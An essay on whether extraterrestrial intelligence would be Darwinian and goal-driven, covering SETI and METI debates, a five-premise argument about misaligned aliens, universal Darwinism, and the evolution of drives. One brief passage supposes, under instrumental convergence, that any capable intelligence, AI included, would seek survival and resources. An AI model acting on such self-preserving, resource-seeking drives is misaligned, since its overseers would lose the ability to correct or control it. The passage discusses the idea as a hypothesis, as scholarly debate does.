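# Would Extraterrestrial Intelligence Be Darwinian and Goal-Driven? The Assumption, Its Critics, and the Comparison with Advanced AI

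## What SETI and METI assume about alien minds

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the scientific effort to detect technological civilisations beyond Earth through their signals or other traces of their technology. Its modern form dates from 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison published a paper in *Nature* on interstellar communication. The astronomer Frank Drake made the first radio search, Project Ozma, soon afterwards. The field has since widened, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) catalogues possible traces ranging from industrial pollutants in a planet's atmosphere to huge structures around stars, many of which a civilisation could leave without meaning to contact anyone. No search has found a technological civilisation so far.

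Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), sometimes called active SETI, is the deliberate transmission of signals towards possible civilisations in the hope of a reply. The first transmission went to Venus in 1962, and the best-known one went from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to the star cluster M13 in 1974. Cortellesi (2020), who defends the practice in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, counted only 16 messages to 26 targets. Vidal and colleagues report that no policy guides or limits such transmissions.

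People have argued over METI since the Arecibo message. Martin Ryle, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, responded to the message by asking the International Astronomical Union to denounce sending messages to the stars, according to the website Centauri Dreams. The dispute intensified again around 2015. John Gertz, a METI opponent, writes for the SETI League that the SETI Institute in California rejected a proposal from Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak to begin high-power transmissions to nearby stars. Vakoch then founded METI International to pursue the same plan, and a group of SETI scientists issued a statement against it.

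Supporters of METI say that other civilisations may be waiting for someone else to speak first, and that Earth's radio leakage has already revealed our presence. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, want a moratorium until there is an international consensus. One scientist who signed the 2015 statement gave a simpler objection in the Huffington Post, "Nobody elected us." That objection would hold even if all aliens were friendly, but most of the other arguments depend on some view of what the listeners are like and what they would want.

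One common view is that aliens will be products of natural selection, so they will have strong drives, and those drives may well conflict with ours. This view contains several claims, and we need to define "natural selection" and "drive" before we can judge them.

### Natural selection and three kinds of purpose

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ from one another, that they pass some of their differences on to their successors, and that those differences affect how many successors they leave. These conditions are not defined in terms of genes, cells or carbon, so it makes sense to ask whether they would hold on another planet.

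A population of 1,000 microbes that reproduce by splitting in two might include ten with a variant, such as a slightly tougher cell wall, that leave on average 1.1 surviving descendants for every one an ordinary microbe leaves. Offspring inherit their parent's type. The ratio of variant to ordinary microbes starts at 10 to 990 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The variant makes up about 2.6% of the population after 10 generations, about half after 48, and more than 99% after 97. These figures are averages, and chance can eliminate a rare variant early on. If offspring did not resemble their parents, the advantage would not pass to the next generation, and if both types left equal numbers of descendants, only chance would change their proportions.

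The microbes in this example don't want anything, but after enough rounds of the process, organisms look as if somebody had designed them for an end. People call this "purpose", a word that can refer to at least three different things.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short, straight runs and occasionally tumbles into a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar around it is rising, so it tends to drift towards food. The behaviour serves an end, but nothing in the cell has to represent sugar or a future in which the cell has eaten. This is as-if purpose, the appearance of design for an end that no mind has in view.

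By contrast, losing water makes an animal thirsty, a state that lasts until it drinks and guides its behavior in many kinds of situations. It may walk to a pool it remembers, dig in a dry riverbed, or risk a waterhole where predators wait. Thirst is a drive, a standing motive like hunger or fear, and it doesn't require the animal to have a plan.

A goal-driven agent is a system that represents possible outcomes and chooses actions because they lead to the outcomes it favours. For example, a traveller who is not thirsty might bury bottles of water along a desert route a week before crossing it, having imagined the crossing with and without water and preferred the first.

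The three kinds of purpose need not occur together. Bacteria are as much products of natural selection as we are, yet they have only the first kind. In principle, something could also plan without having any appetites. Because humans have all three kinds, it is easy to assume without noticing that one implies the next.

### The argument in five premises

The expectation that contact would be dangerous breaks down into five premises:

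1. Alien life evolves by natural selection.
2. Natural selection gives intelligent life strong drives.
3. Those drives set it against outsiders.
4. The drives persist in the advanced civilisations that we might meet.
5. Such a civilisation could act on them against us.

The conclusion is that contact means meeting powerful misaligned agents, meaning agents whose pursuit of their aims would conflict with human interests, with or without malice.

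Writers tend to skip some of the steps. Cortellesi quotes a warning from two evolutionary psychologists, Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller, that METI would advertise Earth's resources while leaving the planet "lightly guarded by a gullible young species". This goes directly from aliens having evolved to their plundering Earth. It may be right, but any of the skipped steps could fail independently of the others.

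Most people grant Premise 1 without discussion, though it is a real question whether alien life must evolve by natural selection or might meet the three conditions only weakly. The other Darwinian premises depend on the answer.

Premises 2 and 3 both raise the question of whether natural selection produces strongly motivated and hostile minds, but they should be kept separate because a species can be strongly motivated without being hostile. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin gives the example of rabbits, which are unaggressive but very expansionist. A civilisation like that would have strong drives and no hostility, and could still be a disaster for its neighbours. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2011), an exchange between the journalist Keith Cooper and the former diplomat Michael Michaud, Cooper reports a darker suggestion from the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, that a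 species might owe its intelligence to fear, having outcompeted its relatives by being hypersensitive to danger. Barkow offered this as one possible history, which is not evidence of how common such a history would be. Cooper also quotes the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who would prefer that nobody reply to an extraterrestrial signal.

Premise 4 concerns what happens to evolved motives over time. Any aliens we meet would probably be long past their evolutionary origins, and their civilisation might be postbiological, meaning that its dominant minds are machines or other designed successors. Evolved motives might not survive that change. But competition among civilisations might favour expansionists whatever their ancestors were like, in which case something close to premise 4 could be true even where the original drives had died out.

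The usual support for premise 5 is a calculation that Centauri Dreams takes from an article by Steven Johnson in the *New York Times Magazine*. Humans have had radio for about a century, in a universe almost 14 billion years old. A civilisation whose history ran ahead of ours by a tenth of one percent would have had radio for 14 million years. The ages of stars also support the premise. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun. Centauri Dreams also cautions that civilisations need not follow the same timeline or keep advancing. Still, anyone we reached would more likely be ahead of us than behind. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) quotes a warning that we know nothing of an alien's intentions, but that "its ability to do us harm, if it so wished, might be absolute".

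If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. That is far from certainty that contact means meeting powerful misaligned agents, though it would still be alarming for anyone considering sending a message.

The conclusion could be true even if the Darwinian premises are false. On one view, instrumental convergence, any capable intelligence would seek survival and resources, however it arose. The premises also differ depending on whether they are about all civilisations, most of them, or at least one within range. The sweeping conclusion requires the premises to hold for most civilisations, but the case against transmitting needs only one, and perhaps only a modest chance of one. What uncertainty about alien motives means for sending messages is therefore a separate question from whether the premises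 are likely. It also involves premise 5, since the answer depends partly on what a distant civilisation could do to us.

The same chain of premises underlies a comparison between aliens and artificial intelligence. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, calls AI effectively an alien intelligence that humans have made on their own planet, and hopes it will teach us something about extraterrestrial intelligence. But engineers build AI systems, so premise 1 does not straightforwardly apply to them. One question is whether AI differs from aliens because it did not evolve, which tests whether premises 1 and 2 matter to the comparison. Another is whether AI systems are now evolving, or acquiring drives in some other way, which tests whether something like those premises is becoming true of machines.

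### Competitors, philosopher-kings and shy neighbours

The five premises are not the official doctrine of either camp. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) describes a wide range of METI opponents, from people who only want messages worded carefully to people who call any transmission potentially catastrophic. Some opponents do expect aliens to be competitors, as their reputation suggests. Stephen Hawking, for example, compared METI to inviting European colonisers onto indigenous peoples' land. Cortellesi, a critic of METI's opponents, complains that they cannot agree whether alien motives are unknowable or malign.

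The complaint is fair, and it also shows that many opponents do not hold the view their critics attack. Gertz says that when a scientist asserts that aliens must be altruistic, we should ask to see the data set, and there is none. Brin insists that no leading dissenter has ever raised alien invasion as a serious likelihood. Michaud sees no basis for assuming either welcome or hostility. Arguments like these require only that premise 5 looks plausible and that nobody can rule out premises 2 to 4.

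Classic SETI was more optimistic about aliens. By Brin's account, Carl Sagan reasoned that species which stayed aggressive after inventing weapons of mass destruction would wipe themselves out, so the old civilisations still around to talk would be peaceable. This is also a kind of selection argument, but it predicts that aggressive lineages die out, whereas the pessimist expects them to take over. Michaud adds that early advocates promoted aliens as "altruistic philosopher-kings" partly because they needed public support for a very speculative project, and a hopeful message attracted more of it.

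Brin and Michaud are critics of METI, and their portrait of the SETI pioneers may be a little unkind. But a milder version of their point is hard to deny, since anyone who listens for a deliberate message is listening for a sender who wanted to send it. Djorgovski says that people who run radio and laser searches assume, beyond the existence of aliens, that the aliens would want to announce themselves, would do it with the technology of mid-20th-century Earth, and would do it in ways we could understand. He thinks this very unlikely. He also recalls that Tesla, Edison and Marconi each believed they had picked up radio signals from Mars, at frequencies that we now know cannot get through the Earth's ionosphere.

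METI's supporters also attribute motives to aliens. Alexander Zaitsev, who has sent several messages, wrote in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that the purpose was to bring our neighbours the "long-expected" news that they are not alone. This assumes that they have been hoping to hear it. According to Brin, Zaitsev attributes the aliens' silence to their cowardice and thinks we should coax them out.

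Recent work still makes such assumptions. Cowing (2026), in *When Should We Listen for Alien Signals?*, reports that researchers at the SETI Institute are using game theory to test whether civilisations might choose a predictable moment to contact Earth. Such work relies on the idea of a focal point, or Schelling point. Two parties who cannot communicate may still meet if each picks the option it expects the other to expect. This is a sensible way to narrow a very large search, but it works only if the aliens want us to find them and have thought about how we think. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that the prevailing scepticism has kept humanity from seeing how trustworthy aliens could help with dangers we have created ourselves.

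Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, argues that SETI projects human motives onto aliens. Long, who has a background in starship design and admits to being an outsider, lists seven assumptions that in Long's view have become something like dogma. One is that interstellar cultures have motives like those of *Homo sapiens*. Long argues that searching for deliberate signals assumes any alien species would share our aspirations "for enquiry, conquest or colonization of other worlds", and that there is no reason to think these are universal. Aliens might hide in order to survive, or might find us dull. Long also asks how we could tell whether a deliberate signal was motivated by curiosity or conquest.

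The charge applies to both hopes and fears. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* argues that the ideologies that lead people to want to colonise space can also make them dread contact, because they imagine aliens colonising us. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), Charles Lineweaver calls SETI "a search for ourselves" and argues from the fossil record that human-like intelligence is peculiar to our own species. He still supports SETI because he may be wrong and the search is cheap.

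Long overstates what a search has to assume. A listener needs only one talkative civilisation within range, not inquisitiveness in every alien species, and Cortellesi bases his defence of SETI on that "at least one". Searches for waste heat or pollution require even less, since those would reveal a civilisation with no wish to talk. Long's own alternatives are also human analogies: Amazonian tribes who keep away from the modern world, a street that avoids a family of convicted felons, a pedestrian who ignores an ant. They are warier than the hopeful comparisons they replace, but they still project human behaviour onto aliens. The review gives good reason to be less sure about alien motives, but it does not show which motives to expect instead.

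Long suggests that curiosity and the growth of industry may be human peculiarities, but makes an exception for survival, which "is likely to be a primary driver for exploration", though we do not know this for sure. The exception is natural, since a lineage that does nothing to keep itself going will not last long on any planet. But bacteria have kept themselves going for billions of years without wanting to, so this reasoning may establish only as-if purpose.

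## Whether alien life must evolve by natural selection

Bacteria that swim towards sugar look designed to feed, even though they don't want the sugar. Natural selection explains this appearance of design on Earth, and premise 1 assumes that it would do so anywhere. Most writers on aliens take this assumption for granted, but *Darwin's aliens* (Levin, Scott and colleagues, 2017), by four biologists at Oxford, gives an argument for it.

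### The argument from apparent design

The argument starts from what makes life noticeable. A living thing stands out from the surrounding rock and gas because it seems to be trying to copy itself and its parts seem to have jobs. Random mutation can change a population, but it is extremely unlikely to produce a limb or an eye in one go. Natural selection can produce one gradually, because whatever copies itself better becomes more common and the next small improvement builds on it. Over time, the organism comes to look designed for copying itself. Apart from a designer, natural selection is the only explanation we have for things that look designed. So any alien we could recognise as alive either evolved by natural selection or, like a robot or an engineered organism, had a designer whose ancestors did.

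The claim that chance alone could not produce complex adaptations is the easiest part to check. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates it with an example that goes back to evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. A combination lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and one 23-letter phrase opens it. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second will need about 10^25 years to open it, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, the lock opens in about ten minutes when the wheels have to come right in a fixed order, and in about a minute and a half when any order will do. For L wheels with b letters each, the random search takes b^L tries on average, the ordered search about bL, and the unordered one about b(ln L + 0.58).

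Evolution has no target phrase, so the lock only measures how long it takes to reach something that improbable. Real lineages probably fall between the two faster cases, since some intermediate forms would die and others would survive.

Chance might produce a planet's first crude replicator, but it won't produce an animal. A big universe doesn't help much, because the length of phrase that a random search can find grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. By Arthur's figures, a billion tries will find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion tries each will find one of about twelve. Running the search on a trillion planets adds only about eight letters.

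*Darwin's aliens* allows two exceptions, both of them simple molecules. One copies itself perfectly every time, so its descendants never differ and selection cannot choose between them. The other copies itself so badly that its line quickly deteriorates. For example, if a chain of 100 units makes ten copies of itself before it breaks up and gets each unit wrong 1% of the time, about 37% of the copies are exact, or nearly four of the ten. At an error rate of 10%, fewer than three copies in 100,000 are exact, and any advantage the chain had is lost within a generation. If such molecules count as life, some alien life might not evolve by natural selection. This hardly matters for SETI, since neither molecule could become complicated enough to build a transmitter.

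The general idea dates from Dawkins's 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism". Lewens (2021), in *Universal Darwinism*, a lecture on how the idea has aged, quotes the paper's central claim that only Darwinian selection is "in principle capable of doing the job" of explaining adaptive complexity. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter by Gary Cziko, makes the more cautious claim that cumulative blind variation and selection is the only such explanation currently available. Cziko's claim leaves open the possibility that another explanation will be discovered, while Dawkins's rules it out.

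*Darwin's aliens* starts with the cautious claim that selection is the only explanation we have, but later makes the bolder claim that without heredity, variation and differential success, aliens "could not be more complicated than a replicating molecule". Lewens grants that adaptation has always needed some interplay of variation and selection at some point in a system's history, but thinks Dawkins's position survives only if we read its key claims in "hedged, vague or loose ways".

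### A definition and a sample of one

The argument can look circular because the Oxford biologists identify life by its apparent purposiveness, then conclude that life must have undergone the process that produces that appearance. They openly call their approach a functional stance, and they add that their prediction would fail if we judged something to be alive and it showed no adaptedness at all.

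The functional definition of life guarantees that everything we call alive will look adapted, but not that selection produced the adaptation. That is an empirical claim that could be false. It would be true by definition only if we also defined adaptation as whatever selection produces, and Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Natural Induction* that we could not then ask about other sources of adaptation. The functional definition is also fairly harmless for SETI. It might wrongly exclude a planet with a diffuse chemistry that should count as alive, but such a chemistry couldn't answer a message.

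All known life descends from a common ancestor, so Earth's millions of species amount to a single case for questions about how life must evolve. Eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times here, which is some reason to expect them elsewhere, but always in lineages that share the same basic genetic machinery. *Why Darwin Needs ET* (Nautilus, 2016) makes the same point about selection itself, arguing that we can't yet check whether evolution on Earth follows a general pattern or an accidental one.

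The philosopher Carol Cleland has long argued that one example of life is too few for a general theory, and that attempts to define life now may reveal more about our language than about the world. Another philosopher, Carlos Mariscal, answers that some generalisations don't depend on the number of examples. On any planet, a cell's volume grows faster than its surface area, which limits its size, and all life has to solve certain problems, such as passing on its characteristics faithfully.

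Mariscal's answer works well for one half of the Darwinian argument, the claim that any population that meets the three conditions will undergo selection. We can know this without finding a second biosphere. In the example of the microbes with tougher cell walls, simple multiplication was enough to show it. But premise 1 depends on the reverse claim, that any complex adaptation must have come from selection, and Cleland's worry applies to that claim. One example of life can show that selection is able to produce complex adaptation, but not that selection is the only process that can. The support for that comes from the weakness of the known alternatives.

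### What the alternatives could build

Some things outlast others without reproducing. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica dissolve and its quartz remains, which is how some beaches form. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has applied a similar idea, selection by survival, to Gaia, the Earth's life and environment viewed as one self-regulating system. Dawkins had objected that Gaia could not evolve by selection, because there is only one of it and it has no offspring. Selection by survival does not require offspring, and *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) argues that differential survival in a varied population, such as many planets, will eventually leave only members whose traits help them persist. A related idea, sequential selection, relies on repeated trials, one after another, instead of many planets.

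In its simplest form, this process does not build anything. Arthur compares it to pouring gravel through a series of finer and finer meshes. The small stones that reach the bottom were already in the gravel at the top, and a single fine mesh would have produced the same result. If one planet in a trillion has an elaborate system for regulating its climate, the extinction of life on the others may explain why only that planet still has life, but it does not explain how the system arose.

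Arthur thinks a single entity can do better if it keeps changing. On this account, cumulative selection needs only that the entity's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that the variation is slow enough not to destroy what has already accumulated. Pando, a huge grove of quaking aspen whose trunks share one root system, meets these conditions. New trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones and last longer where the soil is good, so the grove thickens there over time.

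The other example is Daisyworld, a model planet on which black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the surface while white daisies reflect it and cool the surface. If the planet is too hot, states with many black daisies don't last, and the mixture shifts until the temperature is close to what daisies need. This kind of selection can shape a grove or regulate a planet's temperature, but neither result is much like an eye, and both depend on plants that can already grow and reproduce.

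Philosophers disagree about how much weaker persistence is than reproduction. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) says persistence is less strongly linked to novelty than reproduction is. In a symposium on the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), Daniel Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no grounds for this. One possible reason is that a population can survive many failures. If 999 microbes in 1,000 carry harmful mutations, the remaining one can refill the pond, but a lone Gaia that undergoes a fatal change has no siblings to carry on. Dennett still makes a good broader point, that differential persistence probably prepared the way for the first replicators.

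Early life on Earth may have been less Darwinian than life today. Kalin Vetsigian, Carl Woese and Nigel Goldenfeld proposed in 2006 that early cells shared genes so freely that useful innovations spread through whole communities, instead of passing mainly from parent to offspring. They wanted to explain why almost all organisms use the same genetic code, and why that code is so good at limiting the damage from errors. Cells can use one another's genes only if they read them the same way, so a community that exchanges genes tends to converge on a common code.

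They called this mechanism non-Darwinian, although it still involves variation and the spread of what works, because it lacks separate lineages. That lack probably limits the organisms it can produce, since an organism with many interdependent parts needs its genes to stay together, and constant exchange breaks up good combinations. A biosphere that never left this stage might develop sophisticated chemistry but no animals. By their own account, ordinary descent took over on Earth.

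*Why Darwin Needs ET* describes one hypothetical planet where organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed they did on Earth, and another where large mutations replace gradual change. A large mutation is unlikely to be useful, because many changes would have to be right at once. Lamarckian inheritance is a more plausible alternative to natural selection, and it could be fast. Human culture works a little like this, because people pass on what they have learned. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) argues that we can explain how cultural practices become well adapted without a cultural version of natural selection.

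Dawkins argued in 1983 that Lamarckian inheritance would pass on injuries as well as improvements. A blacksmith's arm gets stronger with use because natural selection built muscles that grow in response to strain. Without that response, his children might inherit his burns but not a stronger arm. Lamarckian inheritance could speed up adaptation in creatures that already respond well to their surroundings, but it doesn't explain where those responses came from. Buckley and colleagues similarly concede that, although brains can adapt by learning without any selection among their parts, selection had to build brains first.

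So a real rival to natural selection has to be simple enough to arise without selection and also has to run without it. Buckley and colleagues believe they have found one, which they call natural induction. Picture a set of weights joined by springs that pull against one another, so that no arrangement lets every spring relax. If someone shakes the set, it settles into whichever tolerable arrangement is nearest. Suppose also that the springs give a little, like old elastic, in whatever position they spend their time. After many rounds of shaking and settling, the stretched springs guide the weights towards better and better arrangements, meaning arrangements with unusually little strain. In the authors' model this amounts to learning, much as a simple neural network learns, and it can generalise beyond the arrangements that the system has already visited. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025),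 in *Evolution by natural induction*, take the idea into evolutionary biology. (This is Michael Levin, a different biologist from the Levin of *Darwin's aliens*.)

Natural induction is the most direct challenge to the bold version of universal Darwinism, and Lewens, who in 2021 still held that adaptation always needs some selection somewhere, co-wrote both papers. It should make us less willing to say that adaptation could not arise without selection. But "better" in the spring model means less strain, and a low-strain arrangement need not feed itself, repair itself or make copies. Someone would have to show that low-strain arrangements do these things often enough for natural induction to produce something like a cell. Until then, natural induction looks more like a source of organisation that selection could act on than a substitute for selection.

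In 2020 Stuart Bartlett and Michael Wong proposed a broader category than life, which they called "lyfe". It covers any system that uses up free energy, amplifies itself, keeps its internal conditions steady and learns about its surroundings. Darwinian evolution counts as one way of learning, so a system that learned by natural induction might be lyfe without being life as we know it. The category is useful when studying unfamiliar atmospheres, but it adds no new mechanism. Whether lyfe could develop technology without selection depends on processes like the ones above, and nobody has shown that any of them could do it alone.

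### Life with foresight

In Nautilus' *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, an extract from a 2021 book, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum admits that selection is not strictly the only way to get complex life, because a sufficiently advanced civilisation could design it. Kershenbaum, who sits on METI International's board of advisers, gives the example of a planet that such a civilisation has stocked with intelligent robots. The robot gazelles know that longer legs would help them escape the robot lions, so they redesign their legs without waiting for a lucky mutation, and the lions rewrite their own software to stalk more quietly.

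Kershenbaum argues that such life could be very intelligent but would not escape the constraints that shape evolved life. Even a perfect engineer would want some offspring that swim and others that fly, so variety would return. Copying errors would also occur, since the universe is partly random and a stray cosmic ray can corrupt any copy. Improving one feature would still make another worse. The robots would still compete with one another, so game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, would apply to them. Kershenbaum writes that if exploitation is advantageous, "exploitation will happen".

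Kershenbaum's argument holds for trade-offs, which follow from limited materials and energy however an organism came about. The claim about exploitation depends on more than that. In an evolving population, exploiters spread when exploitation helps them leave more copies, whether or not anyone wants them to. Among designed creatures that don't pass on their habits in this way, some must want what exploitation would gain them, and that depends on what the designer made them want. Kershenbaum also assumes many separate competitors. Game theory would explain much less about a planet with one designed mind, or with many that share a single purpose. If the robots do copy themselves with errors, and the errors affect how many copies they make, then they are subject to ordinary natural selection.

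Kershenbaum argues that where environments change quickly, Lamarckian organisms, which pass on what they learn in their lifetimes, may gain no advantage from doing so until they can also communicate, cooperate and plan. A civilisation seeding a planet might therefore do better with Darwinian creatures. This is speculation, but it fits the history of human culture, which began only after natural selection had produced animals capable of it.

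For aliens that can build radios or receive radio signals, then, premise 1 looks like the safest of the five. It requires only that natural selection acted at some point in their history, either on them or on whoever made them. It leaves open when selection acted and how strongly.

### Darwinian by degrees

Godfrey-Smith argues that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. We can ask how far a population has each of several properties, and treat each property as one dimension of a space. Populations that score high on every dimension are paradigmatic cases, which can evolve new and complicated structures, while those that score low on one or more are marginal. As O'Connor (2012) notes in a review of Godfrey-Smith's book, he calls the list of properties incomplete, but the five main ones are enough to compare two imaginary biospheres.

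One hypothetical form of alien life consists of flat organisms that float in the upper air of a warm planet, absorb light through their skins and reproduce by splitting. They use no DNA and look like nothing on Earth. Another is a single living ocean that covers its planet and regulates the temperature. *Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) examines a possibility of this kind, taken from Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel *Solaris*.

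| Property | What happens when it is low | The floaters | The ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | Copying errors destroy improvements | High | No offspring, though its present state carries over into its future |
| Abundance of variation | Selection has little to work on | High | One individual, whose regions differ |
| Competition over reproduction | One member's success costs the others little | High, for light | None between oceans, and little among its cells |
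| Smoothness of fitness, so that small changes have small effects | The population gets stuck on poor designs | Fairly high | Hard to say |
| Dependence of success on an organism's own character | Luck decides, and the population drifts | High | Partial, since an asteroid could kill the best-regulated ocean |

The floaters are strange but fully Darwinian, so exotic chemistry alone does not weaken premise 1. The ocean is at best a marginal case of a Darwinian organism, though it may be the more impressive of the two.

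The cells in our own bodies show how something like the ocean could come about. They vary, divide and pass on their mutations, so they form a Darwinian population, but a weak one, because whether a cell's descendants reach the next generation depends mostly on whether it is in the skin or the ovary and hardly at all on its own characteristics. Godfrey-Smith uses the term "de-Darwinising" for the process in which parts become worse Darwinian individuals as the larger organism becomes a better one. In the symposium, Kim Sterelny gives the example of a worker ant, whose cells are much less obviously a Darwinian population than the ants are.

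Dawkins's objection to strong versions of Gaia also applies to an ocean-sized organism, because nothing stops some of its cells from benefiting themselves at the expense of the whole. Janković and colleagues reply that living planets without such cells would go extinct less often, that this behavior might be possible only for a limited time, and that our own cells contain descendants of once-independent bacteria that show no sign of returning to independent life.

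The reply about extinction is weak on timing, because defecting cells could multiply within days, while selection among planets would take many millions of years. The comparison with bacteria is better but still imperfect. *Darwin's aliens* reports that such complete cooperation requires the parts to have almost perfectly matching interests, which usually come from a bottleneck, such as the single fertilised cell from which an animal grows. Bottlenecks helped those partnerships, but an ocean that never reproduces doesn't pass through one. Janković and colleagues do mention that living matter might travel between planetary systems, and a few cells on a rock that founded a new ocean would be a kind of bottleneck. But the ocean would then be reproducing, so it would no longer be such a marginal case.

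Godfrey-Smith admits that these properties are hard to measure, but suggests that rough scores, perhaps only high and low, may be enough because the space is a guide to thinking. O'Connor doubts that rough scores solve the problem. In one population, small changes might have moderately predictable effects everywhere. In another, half of the possible changes might do nothing while the other half have wild effects. The two could have the same average smoothness score yet evolve quite differently, and it isn't obvious that either should count as high or low. We can still use rough scores to distinguish the floaters from the ocean, but probably not to rank two oceans.

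A biosphere's present position in Godfrey-Smith's space also doesn't show how it got there. The ocean might have formed early, from microbes, before anything on the planet had a nervous system. If it later developed a mind, it would have done so without ever having had, as a whole, a rival, a parent or a predator. Or it might have formed late, when many clever, competing animals merged into one, in which case its motives could have as Darwinian an origin as ours. Both oceans would occupy the same point in the space today. The ancestors of both almost certainly underwent selection at some stage, but for guessing what either ocean wants, it matters more whether selection was still acting strongly when its mind took shape.

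## Whether natural selection produces strongly motivated and hostile minds

An alien whose mind evolved under strong natural selection might have wants as urgent as ours, as premise 2 requires. Premise 3 also requires those wants to make the alien hostile to outsiders. The only evidence about either premise comes from life on Earth, and it supports premise 2 much better than premise 3.

### From selection to drives

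Natural selection favours inherited behaviour that leaves more surviving descendants than the alternatives do. Biologists call an organism's success at this its fitness, but organisms don't generally try to be fit. The males of a jewel beetle in Western Australia look for females, which are big, brown and shiny with dimpled wing cases. Some beer bottles share these features, and biologists have found males trying to mate with bottles discarded by the roadside. These males are acting on an inherited disposition to mate with things that look a certain way, not on a calculation of how many offspring they will have.

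The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that this is the normal case, describing organisms as adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximisers. People want sex because that desire led to children in the past, but those who use contraception can satisfy the desire without having children, and most see no contradiction in doing so.

Natural selection tends to give animals simple rules because they can't predict how each choice will affect their reproductive success. An animal deciding whether to eat a berry can't know how the berry will affect the number of its grandchildren, but it can tell whether the berry is sweet. Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, add that reproductive success is relative, so an animal needs only to do better than its rivals. Quick rules that work with little information therefore tend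 to beat elaborate calculation.

Some of these rules are reflexes, such as blinking when something flies at the eye. A reflex is enough when the same response is nearly always right. When the right response varies, a drive such as thirst can work better, because it fixes what the animal wants but not how the animal gets it. One drive can also override another, as when a hungry fox's fear of a wolf makes it abandon its meal. These advantages are the main reason to expect drives in creatures that have several needs and live in changeable places.

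It is also a reason not to predict how aliens would behave by asking what would give them the most descendants. None of their distant ancestors received a radio message from another star, so their inherited dispositions would not have evolved to handle one, just as the beetle's had not evolved to handle a beer bottle. Their reaction might depend on which of those dispositions the message happened to trigger.

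### From finding food to having ideas

Todd and Miller try to predict some of those dispositions. They argue that evolution tends to copy adaptations for physical problems, such as finding food, and rework them to deal with mates, friends and rivals, then rework those to deal with ideas. The reworked adaptations keep traces of their original function, so if we know what problems an alien's ancestors faced, we can make some guesses about how the alien thinks.

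Todd and Miller's main example is the search for food. Food tends to come in patches, partly because plants and animals reproduce near where they already live, and they expect the same on any inhabited world. An animal therefore has to decide when to leave one patch for the next. Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 as the easy ones run out, and the next bush is two minutes' walk away. An animal that leaves after three minutes collects 24 berries every five minutes, or 4.8 a minute, which is the best rate it can get. If the next bush is six minutes away, it should stay for four minutes. The general rule, which biologists call the marginal value theorem, is to leave when the current patch yields less per minute than the animal could average across the whole area, counting travel.

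Many animals approximate this by leaving once they have gone a certain time without finding anything. People seem to do something similar when searching memory. Asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes, they typically list several from one group, such as big cats, then jump to another, such as pets or seafood. In another experiment, people who stayed longer in each patch of a spatial search task also stayed longer in each patch of memory during an anagram puzzle.

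This could mean that we think with mechanisms that evolved for foraging, as Todd and Miller believe, or only that good search strategies are similar whatever the target. Walking to a distant patch takes energy, but jumping to a distant memory may take almost none. Todd and Miller suggest that if so, and people still search their memories locally, the foraging explanation is probably right. That would be decent evidence about humans, but it wouldn't show how often other lineages reuse foraging mechanisms for thought.

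Todd and Miller argue that large organisms everywhere will have parasites, so intelligent aliens will probably have something like disgust, which keeps an animal away from rotting meat and sick companions. According to a University of Cambridge article on Simon Conway Morris's work, even leaf-cutter ants show it. In humans, disgust has spread to sexual acts and to moral offences such as cheating. Todd and Miller propose that it may also extend to bad ideas, as "intellectual disgust", though they offer less evidence for this.

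The other pathway starts with signals such as antlers and peacocks' tails, which impress rivals or mates because a weak animal can't sustain them. Todd and Miller think human intelligence, language and art evolved partly from the same kind of display, since a brain is hard to build well and a clever performance is hard to fake. They expect intelligent aliens to come from social species that reproduce sexually and choose clever mates. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), part of an online debate at Cato Unbound, also says that mate choice increased human intelligence, along with predation.

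Some of the three pathways would produce more demanding creatures than others. Hunger fades after a meal, and disgust fades once its cause is out of reach. Display has no such limit, because a display works only if it is better than a rival's. Competition for mates and status is therefore the part of this account most likely to produce aliens who never have enough.

### Plants, ants and octopuses

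Plants and bacteria evolved by natural selection without acquiring drives. Plants still shade out their neighbours, and some poison the soil around them, so a living thing can do its rivals a lot of harm without having drives. Todd and Miller can accept this, since their pathway starts with organisms that move about looking for things.

Aliens descended from something like a plant would be a problem for the argument that natural selection produces hostile minds, but there may not be many of them. Cockell and Lee, in *Interstellar predation*, accept that energy from light or chemical reactions could in theory support intelligence. They still think intelligent aliens are likely to eat other organisms, as so much life on Earth does.

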